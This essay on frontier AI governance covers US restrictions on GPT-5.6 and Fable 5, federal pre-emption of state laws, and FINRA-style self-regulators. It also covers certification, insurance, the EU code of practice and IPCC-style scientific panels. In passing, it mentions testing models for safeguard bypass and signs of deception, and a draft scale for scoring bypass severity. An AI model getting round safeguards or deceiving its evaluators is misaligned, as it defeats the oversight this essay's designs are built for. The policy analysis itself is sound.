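The White House cybersecurity and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a source who explained that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

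OpenAI had already been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. It expected a staggered release, but did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the number to about 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The limited release began on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that this process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept useful tools from businesses and from people defending computer networks. OpenAI had also judged the model to be below its own Critical threshold. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some parts of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack on its own.

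The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a source described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official denied that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

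The official was right about the law, since the government had cited no power to stop OpenAI. But after what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had reason to treat the request as an order, and a company that does so has no written decision to challenge in court.

### Whether the government acted arbitrarily

Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its limits as voluntary, while the export order gave Anthropic no choice. The government treated two models with similar abilities differently, and it reportedly had no plans to put export controls on others. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and the company was fighting that decision in court. When the export order came out, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "every passing day" proved the blacklisting right.

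The different treatment also has an innocent explanation. According to the government, Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw its model, while OpenAI cooperated before its launch. A regulator may reasonably save orders for companies that refuse requests. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 suggest that the administration was worried about a type of model, not just about Anthropic.

It is unclear from the public evidence whether officials wanted to punish Anthropic, but they had no published rules on how dangerous a model must be before the government acts, who decides, or how a company can appeal. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless". Anthropic had said it wanted government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Published rules would have protected the government too, because if Anthropic's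 model was more dangerous than others, officials could have pointed to the test it had failed.

These cases are also evidence that states can act quickly. Commerce acted three days after Anthropic released its models, faster than any legislature could. It could do so because it used an existing law written for other purposes, but that choice caused most of the complaints about unfairness. Aviation regulators avoid this problem because their emergency powers are written in advance, so they can ground an aircraft within a day under rules the manufacturer already knows.

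### How much officials understood

The government's testers seem to have been competent. Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" after discussions with officials and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He had good reason to praise an administration that could delay his next product, but the changes to the model suggest that the testing found something useful. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong.

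On 12 June, the US government withdrew Fable 5 on the basis of one outside report, even though it had helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before its release. It reversed the decision after two more weeks of discussion. The main problem seems to have been that the process did not require experts' findings before the Commerce Department acted, rather than a shortage of experts. The FAA had a similar weakness when it left the 737 MAX in service despite its own analysts' warning, although it did too little and Commerce may have done too much.

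Officials also depended heavily on companies. Amazon supplied the warning about Fable 5, Anthropic built the fix, and OpenAI's staff explained GPT-5.6 to the people testing it. Anthropic has since promised to lend government evaluators its technical staff and give them computing power. This will help the evaluators, but it could also make it harder for them to reach conclusions the company dislikes.

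Governments and developers also lack a shared way to judge how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a technique on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond what other tools already offer?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does an attacker need to use it?
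- How easily can someone find out about it?

According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question because weaker models could do the same work. A scale like this would have given Commerce and Anthropic something specific to argue about in June. But if companies alone decide the scores, they will have a reason to rate their own failures as minor.

### How far governments can reach

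Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, so Washington's order against the company cut off customers in every country. Governments can also regulate foreign companies that sell in their markets. The EU AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in Europe, wherever it is based. Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks in 2023, until OpenAI gave users more information and more control over their data.

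State power over frontier AI has drawbacks for the people it is meant to protect. Meta kept some models out of Europe in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. In June, foreign customers learned that an American official could cut them off without notice. *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by two scholars at Fudan University in China, argues that Anthropic's alignment with American national security policy did not spare it from the order, and that the order damaged its business abroad.

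Controlling one company does not control an ability that other companies' models share. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was one of the models that reproduced the work in Amazon's report. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have used Kimi for those tasks, while American companies that used Fable 5 to find their own flaws also lost access. The order made more sense as a precaution against what Fable 5 might do that other models could not. Such an advantage lasts only until foreign developers catch up.

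### The bills that Congress blocked

After the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, some senators wanted more than voluntary review. In September, negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Two senators tried to pass AI bills faster by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if nobody objects. John Kennedy, a Republican, sought consent for his AI Emergency Button Act in mid-September, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), but another Republican objected. On 29 September Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a bill that would make safety reviews compulsory, and a Republican objection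 blocked that too. Warner promised to keep trying, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

A single objection can block a bill in this way, so these failures do not show that most senators opposed mandatory reviews. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported the same day that the wider negotiations were also in trouble and that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November elections. That afternoon Trump and six companies signed their voluntary accord.

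The criticism that governments act too slowly applies most strongly to Congress. The executive branch restricted two companies' models within a month, while Congress could not agree on a law setting out how to do so. The companies are not entirely to blame for the delay, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both published plans for a federal law in June.

### Whether federal law should override state laws

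Under the doctrine of pre-emption, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Roll Call, 2025). That September, Cruz proposed a new plan to end what he and Trump called a "patchwork" of state rules.

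A president can have the federal government challenge a state law in court, but he cannot cancel the law by executive order. After Trump issued an order on national AI policy in December 2025, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Members of Congress from both parties then drafted the Great American AI Act, which Pillsbury describes as a federal framework that would temporarily override certain state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the bill would leave Illinois's SB 315 in place. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, still objected that the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A federal floor would let states set stricter rules, but a ceiling would not.

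The best argument for a single federal law is that a model is the same product in every state. Fifty sets of tests could cost a great deal and add little safety. But different laws do not always mean more work for a developer. If California requires an incident report within 15 days and New York requires one within 72 hours, reporting within 72 hours satisfies both. The serious problem is incompatible requirements, such as one state requiring a developer to keep users' conversations for safety investigations and another requiring it to delete them. Congress could override rules of that kind without preventing states from setting stricter rules on everything else.

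A broad ban would also remove laws that have little to do with frontier risks. In September, Newsom signed two such laws. One requires companion chatbots to have procedures for users in crisis, and the other stops employers from relying solely on AI to decide whether to discipline or fire workers. Haworth fears that the federal bill would remove protections like these and offer nothing in return.

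The Senate draft offered a better trade on catastrophic risks because it would let the federal government block a model, which neither California nor New York can do. Congress could still make the trade safer by letting state laws lapse only after the federal agency had hired its testers and completed its first reviews. Banning state laws without creating such an agency would leave developers with fewer binding duties than they had when California's law took effect in January 2026.

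## Industry-funded regulators under government supervision

While senators argued over a federal AI regulator, support grew for one funded by AI companies and modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American stockbrokers must join and obey. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) names Hassabis, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Dave McCormick as supporters. Such a body could draw on the companies' money and expertise, and its rules would be legally binding, unlike voluntary promises.

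### How FINRA works

FINRA is a non-profit corporation with duties that Congress has set in law.

- Almost every firm that trades securities for the American public must join. Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) puts the membership at more than 3,200 firms and dates the general requirement to 1983.
- Members pay fees that depend on their revenue, staff and trades.
- FINRA writes rules for its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, publishes each proposed rule for comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself.
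- Examiners inspect each firm every one to four years, depending on how risky they think it is.
- FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member. An accused firm gets a hearing before a FINRA official and two people from the industry. It can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.
- Public members must outnumber industry representatives on the board.

FINRA's largest fine so far is the $57 million it imposed on the trading app Robinhood in 2021. It also ordered the company to pay customers about $13 million.

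The SEC used to supervise private regulators less closely. In 1934 Congress left the stock exchanges to govern themselves, and an early SEC chairman, William O. Douglas, said the government would keep a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) explains that self-regulation left gaps, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC power over more of the private bodies' rules and punishments. Today the private regulator does most of the daily work, but the government increasingly decides what its rules say.

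### FINRA's record

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed its dealers. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers rarely quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, such as $10⅛. This kept the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to enforce its own rules against the dealers, and made it spend $100 million on better surveillance.

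FINRA and its predecessor regularly inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm but missed the largest Ponzi scheme in history, which collapsed in 2008. Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran the fraud through an advisory business that was outside FINRA's authority. The SEC had authority over that business and received repeated warnings about it, but also failed to stop the fraud. The case shows that a private regulator can miss misconduct outside its authority, but not that a public agency would have done better.

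Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public register of brokers in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Around half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of that half found another in the industry within a year, even though FINRA had made their records public. Past offenders were five times as likely as other advisers to commit misconduct.

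In 2022 FINRA began applying a rule aimed at firms that hire many such people. Under the rule, FINRA can label a firm "restricted" and require it to set money aside for customers' claims. Fortune (2026) reports that FINRA gave no firm the label in the first year, although a consultancy had identified at least 13 candidates.

An AI version of FINRA would have far fewer members. FINRA can expel one firm without much effect on the other 3,200. An AI body might start with only the six companies that signed the White House accord, and if they shared the costs equally, each would supply a sixth of the budget. Expelling one would take a leading developer's products off the American market, so the threat of expulsion would be hard to believe. The Washington Examiner, which thinks the idea may be the best available, accepts that having so few members increases the risk of regulatory capture.

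### What ratings and audits show about who pays

FINRA mostly checks how brokers behave, but an AI body would judge products before companies sell them. Credit-rating agencies do something similar when they estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings. The agencies then began to charge the companies and banks that issue bonds. These issuers could take their business to whichever agency gave the highest ratings.

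Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled risky mortgages into securities and needed top ratings to sell them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated for Congress, found that in 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Moody's later downgraded 83% of that year's top-rated mortgage securities. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a board assign a rating agency to each new security of this kind, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea. Anthropic's suggestion of assigning evaluators to AI companies at random would address the same problem of companies choosing their own evaluators.

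A single compulsory body would also stop companies from choosing a lenient tester. The companies could still jointly oppose a larger budget for the body, or hint that they would support a rival scheme in Congress.

Auditors lost much of their power to regulate themselves after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. Large accounting firms had been reviewing one another's work. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from the company in 2000 for its audit and another $27 million for consulting and other services. Weeks after the collapse, Deloitte, another large firm, gave Andersen a clean review.

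In July 2002 Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose members the SEC appoints. Business still funds it, through a compulsory levy on listed companies, but the auditors it inspects neither choose its leaders nor control its budget. In 2023 its inspectors found serious shortcomings in 46% of the audits they examined. The inspectors look for risky cases, so that share overstates how common bad audits are, but it shows that they were willing to criticise.

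The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is independent, but its inspection plans still leaked to KPMG, one of the accounting firms it inspects. Between 2015 and 2017, board employees who hoped to work at KPMG, and former employees who already did, passed on confidential lists of the audits the board was going to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI developer that hired a regulator's testers could learn the questions in a secret test in the same way.

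### Hassabis's plan

Hassabis proposed a Standards Body in July 2026, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. The plan would take effect in stages:

1. The body chooses benchmarks and sets thresholds on them. A model that reaches the thresholds is "Frontier-class", whichever country it comes from and whether or not its developer publishes the weights. Less capable models from start-ups and universities are exempt.
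2. The body encourages frontier developers to publish technical details, vet key staff, protect their systems and spend enough on safety research.
3. Developers voluntarily share new models for up to 30 days before release. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, attempts to get round safeguards, and signs of deception.
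4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model must pass them before its developer can offer it in the United States.
5. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical flaws.
6. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers.

Developers would at first help the regulator design its tests, which it might update every three months. Later the regulator would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers could not train models on the exact questions. Industry would provide most of the money to run large tests and hire good staff.

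Hassabis does not say who would decide when the tests were reliable enough to move from the third stage to the fourth, which is the most important step. Developers would have a reason to keep finding faults in the tests. The voluntary period has a maximum length but no minimum, so a company could hand over a model three days before launch. A required pass before release would not cover training, and neither would Anthropic's proposed power to block models.

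A supervised body could make a slowdown in AI development easier to defend under antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let the exchange fix its members' commissions because Congress had given the SEC power to oversee them. If Congress gave an agency similar power over the pace of AI development, companies that slowed down on the supervised body's instructions would have a much better defence than companies that agreed among themselves to slow down.

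### What happened to the administration's version

Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a similar one. The proposed regulator would report to the SEC, and AI companies and Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks would help set its standards, according to the Bloomberg story as carried by Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan. Officials wanted to give developers more certainty after the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both praised Hassabis's version.

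The report left open which tests the regulator would use, how it would get its money and what the SEC would do. The SEC knows how to supervise a private regulator, but its expertise is in investments, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet listed companies.

Officials then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for frontier developers, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. An executive order could not have given the SRO FINRA's powers anyway, because those come from an act of Congress. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

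The White House accord two weeks later partly revived the idea by encouraging companies to meet regularly and agree on safety standards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen predicted that Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, would implicitly approve the six signatories forming an SRO. Clayton once chaired the SEC and oversaw FINRA. According to Stan, one of the task force's vice-chairs is Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who had urged people to be suspicious of calls for an antitrust exemption.

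The deadlines the task force announced in December do not require a common body. Each company will choose and hire its own auditor, a freedom that caused trouble in credit ratings.

### Money, secrets and weak tests

Soon after Hassabis's essay, Nguyen and colleagues raised five design questions about the FINRA model, covering independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. They see these questions as reasons to design the body carefully, not to delay it.

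On independence, they compare industry funding to the credit-rating system. FINRA's public majority is a partial answer, but they warn of "composition drift", in which public members' own conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from the public's priorities. They would therefore keep industry money out of defining "safe". *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a Lawfare article, argues in reply that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that an SRO would replace some of this with a formal process in which government and outsiders have a role. This is a good argument for preferring an SRO to the present system, but a weaker one for preferring it to a public body, which could also draw on the industry's money through a compulsory levy.

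Unlike FINRA, a body with early access to every frontier model would have to deal with national security. It would be among the most valuable targets in the world for spies, and some of its findings would be dangerous to publish. Nguyen and colleagues would have a small group with security clearance tell the testers about real threats, without letting intelligence agencies write the tests. Under their proposal, overall ratings would be public, detailed findings would go only to the developer, and the details of dangerous abilities would be classified. They want these limits in place from the start because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined what should be secret.

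The multi-year funding agreements would also guarantee testers access to developers' models, including those used only internally. A developer could then not quietly withdraw either funding or access while continuing the other. Testers would need stable careers, scholarships and conflict-of-interest rules, so that the job was not just a step towards working for a developer.

The weakness of current tests is harder to fix. A test result goes out of date when the developer changes the model, so Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead. In the chemical industry, certifying companies' management systems had no discernible effect on their pollution, which is a reason not to rely on this approach alone. A regulator could check the process throughout the year and also run its own surprise tests.

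People disagree about whether other countries would trust such a body. *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, suggests that they might accept independent evaluators more readily than a process the US government ran alone. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies to resist an industry-funded American body, and would reserve seats for allies and public-interest groups. Both could be right, since giving allies a real vote would keep either the US government or industry from controlling the body alone. In the October article, Nguyen also suggested admitting banks and health-care companies that use frontier models. If the body rejected their advice, they could say so publicly or appeal to a government overseer.

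Other critics think the approach gives industry too large a role. In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026) objects that companies are warning about their own technology while asking for more freedom to regulate themselves. Wilkins wants workers and civil society to take part. In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, a Roosevelt Institute article, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organizations (SROs) but says they cannot replace public oversight.

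The 2008 crisis supports Steele's argument. FINRA could inspect brokerage firms, but it had no authority over mortgage lenders or the insurer AIG, where much of the danger had built up. An AI body that tested models for hacking and biological weapons would similarly do little about fraud, discrimination or lost jobs. Its supporters can reply that they never meant it to address those problems, but politicians might still treat it as a complete answer and block other laws in return for creating it.

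### Whether the Constitution allows it

Courts have said that Congress can let private bodies help regulate only if public officials keep the final say, a rule called the private nondelegation doctrine. FINRA recently faced a challenge under this rule after it tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, through a fast procedure. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review the case. *Alpine Securities Corp. v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), a Harvard Law Review comment, describes how a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA in July 2023. In November 2024 the court ruled two to one that the procedure was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025).

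Morgan argues that FINRA's leaders exercise executive power without the presidential appointment that the Constitution requires, and that a similar regulator for AI would have the same defect. Ryan (2026), in *Quasi-Governmental Prosecution After Jarkesy*, raises the right to a jury trial. The title refers to a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court held that defendants have this right when the SEC seeks to fine them for securities fraud. These arguments have not yet led to FINRA's abolition, but they mean that Congress could not safely copy it.

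Frazier sees a dilemma in how closely the government should supervise the private body. Under loose supervision, people who answer to nobody could keep a company out of the market. Tight supervision would subject every decision to approvals and appeals, eliminating the speed that made self-regulation attractive.

Frazier's solution is to split the body up. A private evaluator for hacking risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier and set minimum standards. The evaluators could update their tests freely, but an agency would have to make any decision to block a model or punish its developer, or quickly review the decision before it took effect. Congress would set deadlines for these reviews in advance.

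This division of powers is probably the best answer to the constitutional problem. The appeals court worried that FINRA could destroy a firm before any official had looked at the case, whereas a developer whose model waits a few days for a decision suffers much less. But splitting the tests among several bodies makes a safe model more likely to fail. If four evaluators each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 34%. Developers would then press all of them to be lenient. Someone would also have to look for dangers that combine fields, such as a model that hacks into a laboratory to obtain a pathogen.

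The courts have created both obstacles to using private regulators and reasons to use them. *Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that recent rulings have made agencies' rules and penalties easier to challenge, so governing AI will depend more on self-regulation with federal support. However, this support would come from the same weakened agencies.

### A standards board outside the president's control

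Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A FINRA for AI would therefore ultimately answer to an official whom the president could fire.

Gadinis would instead have an independent board write standards and auditors check that developers meet them. Companies already have many of the procedures this would require. Microsoft has internally reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive uses since 2019, and one review led it to refuse to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. But no outsider confirms that companies follow their own procedures.

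The precedent for this kind of regulator is in accounting. National professional bodies founded an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it themselves for decades. In 2001, after the US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise its rules, the committee became a board whose full-time members gave up their jobs with accounting firms and companies. Since 2009, a group of public authorities has been able to veto appointments to the foundation that oversees the board, but it cannot veto the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

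This design protects the people who write the rules better than FINRA's does, but not completely. During the 2008 crisis, after pressure from the European Union, the international board skipped its usual consultation and let banks reclassify some investments that were losing value. A standards board also could not stop a dangerous model. Companies follow accounting standards because the law requires them to publish audited accounts and the SEC can punish them for false ones. An AI standard would need similar backing, and the White House would again control part of the enforcement unless Congress gave the final decision to a court.

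### Licensed competitors, certification and insurance

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments license several private regulators. The government would set the result it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents. Every developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving the result, and the government would audit them and withdraw licences from those that failed.

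Supervising industry-funded regulators by their results works best when failures are common enough to count. Suppose a careless regulator allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year. The chance that it has a clean record after ten years is 0.999<sup>10</sup>, or 99%, so the government could not tell it from a careful one by its results. Officials would have to understand its methods, which takes the expertise the scheme was meant to let them do without. The regulator might also have a stronger incentive to be lenient than rating agencies had, because with only about five large customers, it could lose a fifth of its income if one left.

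Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, would make private regulation optional. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed that government license private bodies to certify developers. A certified developer would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. If the government revoked a certifier's licence for laxity, every developer it had certified would lose that protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid the most lenient certifier. An early version of California's SB 813 offered certified developers a similar defence.

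How much developers value the legal protection that comes with certification depends on how much they fear being sued. A reckless company will not bother to join if courts rarely hold developers responsible for what customers do. The protection is valuable when courts often do, but people harmed with the help of a certified model may then get no compensation from its maker.

Under compulsory insurance, a developer could not release a frontier model without cover for the damage it might do. The insurer would inspect the developer and charge more for worse safeguards. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected loss is $10 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the insurer $5 million a year. If the insurer passed that saving on through lower premiums, the developer would gain by spending $3 million a year on the safeguard.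 But if the policy covered only the first $1 billion of damage, the safeguard would save the insurer $500,000 a year, and the developer would not buy it for the lower premium alone.

Nuclear power shows how an industry can cover larger losses than each company's own insurance would. American law requires operators to buy about $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, all operators must contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. A similar fund for AI would give developers a reason to watch one another. But reactor insurers can base their prices on decades of operating records, while an AI insurer would have to guess at the chance of a disaster that has never happened. And no fund could pay for a pandemic that killed millions.

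### The European code of practice

The European Union combined outside expertise with the law differently, by having independent experts lead the drafting of the AI Act's code of practice. The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, began work in autumn 2024. About a thousand people from companies, universities and civil society took part, and model developers had their own workshops with the chairs. Campaign groups complained that this gave large companies too much influence. The European Commission published the final version in July 2025 and endorsed it the next month.

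The code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. It covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Each developer must test for these dangers, usually with outside evaluators, and give the AI Office a report on the model. The chapter also sets reporting deadlines, where the Act requires only that developers report "without undue delay". A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, and ten days to report a death.

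OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must show in some other way that it does. The code's main advantage over a purely voluntary promise is that companies that reject the private experts' version of the rules are still bound by the Act. Its main weakness is that each developer proposes its own levels of acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge a level it considers too high, but only if it has staff who can defend a different one.

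### A failed test a week before launch

Suppose a tester finds, a week before launch, that a model will build a working attack on hospital networks despite its safeguards. The fix takes 30 days, which would delay the launch by 23 days and, at $10 million in lost sales per day, cost the developer $230 million. The result differs under each regulatory design.

| Design | Who learns of the failure? | Who can stop the release? | Who pays? |
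|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer, its auditor and its board committee | The developer | The developer pays the auditor |
| Hassabis, voluntary stage | The standards body, the developer and any federal agency that helped with the test | The developer | Mostly industry, through the body's funding |
| Hassabis, compulsory stage | The same | The standards body, by refusing a pass | Mostly industry |
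| Frazier's specialised bodies | The evaluator for hacking risks and the agency above it | The agency, or the evaluator after a quick review | Frazier leaves this open |
| Gadinis's standards board | The developer and its auditor | The developer, unless a law adds enforcement | Developers, if the scheme follows accounting |
| Licensed private regulators | The regulator the developer chose | That regulator, with government behind it | The developer, through fees |
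| Ball's certification | The certifier | The developer, which may lose its legal protection if it goes ahead | The developer; victims may bear some losses if the model is certified |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, if the policy requires disclosure | The insurer, by refusing cover | The developer through premiums, then the insurer up to the policy's limit |
| EU code and AI Act | The developer and any outside evaluator, then the AI Office | The developer must hold back under the code; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | The developer, plus a fine if it breaks the Act |

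Under the accord, the developer could launch on time without breaking any law. The voluntary federal review that Trump ordered in June would not prevent the launch even if officials had seen the test, because it gives them no authority to block one, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The Commerce Department might try another export-control order, but that would raise the same legal doubts as before.

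European officials could act, but they might learn of a failed test late, because the code lets a developer submit its report on the day the model goes on the market. By then the developer has announced the product and customers expect it. Requiring developers to report a failed test within a day or two would give the AI Office time to intervene and would place little burden on companies.

The insurer would refuse cover if it expected to pay more in claims than it could charge, but a developer facing a $230 million loss might offer a large extra premium to launch on time. If the policy's limit was well below the damage that attacks on hospitals could do, the insurer might accept, and patients would bear the rest of the risk. A licensed regulator could have a similar financial reason to approve the launch if the developer threatened to move to a competing regulator, unless the government barred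 companies from switching after a failed test.

The compulsory version of Hassabis's plan is the clearest answer, because the model cannot go on sale until it passes testing. But if the tester misread the evidence, the developer would lose $10 million for each day the appeal took, and none of the proposals specifies who would compensate it. Frazier's fixed deadlines would limit that loss, and a supervising agency could let the developer release the model with its hacking abilities switched off during the appeal.

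Oversight is hardest when the developer's own staff run the test and no outsider sees the result. The standards body, the certifier and the insurer can then count on learning the result only if the developer has a duty to report it and faces a penalty for hiding it. Requiring models to pass a test can also encourage a company to test less before it hands one over, since it cannot be accused of hiding a danger it never looked for. To avoid this, a regulator would have to treat a problem the company reports early and honestly more leniently than a failure the regulator's own testers discover.

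## Scientific bodies that advise and test for governments

Any AI regulator depends on someone who can reliably determine what a model can do and how much harm it might cause. One proposal is for scientists to make these assessments and governments to decide how to respond. This would spare scientists from policing their colleagues and officials from having to master the details of model training. Governments would still decide how much risk to accept, as the legitimacy argument requires.

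Two kinds of body supply this evidence. Some review the published research on a subject and report what it shows, while others test particular models. Reviewing bodies can work mostly from published sources, but testing bodies need access to the model, which usually only the developer can provide.

### How the climate panel works

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 through two United Nations agencies. It does no research of its own, and its authors are unpaid. A report goes through four main steps:

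1. Member governments agree on an outline and nominate experts.
2. A bureau of scientists, which the governments elect, chooses the authors.
3. The authors assess the published research and write drafts, which other experts and then governments review.
4. Government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line, at a meeting that usually lasts about a week. Every sentence needs consensus, and authors attend to reject wording that the full report does not support.

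For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 studies and dealt with about 78,000 review comments.

Line-by-line approval lets governments influence the wording, but a government that has approved a sentence finds it harder to reject the science later. In Madrid in 1995, delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a statement that people were affecting the climate. Delegates argued over a single adjective before agreeing on a "discernible human influence". By 2021 every member government accepted that human influence was "unequivocal". Governments can also use the process to remove inconvenient facts. In 2014 they cut a summary's figures comparing the emissions of richer and poorer countries, although the figures stayed in the full report.

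### Why the ozone panels led to firmer limits

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, developed countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The treaty also required its members to reconsider the limits at least every four years, with advice from expert panels. There are now three panels, which cover the state of the ozone layer, the effects on health and the environment, and the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals.

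In 1989 the first panel reports concluded that CFCs and similar chemicals had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, and that the 1987 limits would not stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. They also concluded that industry could replace nearly all CFCs by 2000. The next year the treaty's members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. In 1992 developed countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

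The treaty makes such changes fairly easy. If a chemical is already on the list, members can adopt a stricter timetable by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails, and the new timetable binds every member without further ratification. World production of ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by about 99%.

Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, by contrast, rose by more than 60% between 1990 and 2024. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for developed countries, but the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target.

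Cost explains the difference between governments' responses to ozone depletion and climate change better than scientific certainty does. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only a few per cent of its revenue, and it could sell the replacements. By contrast, fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy.

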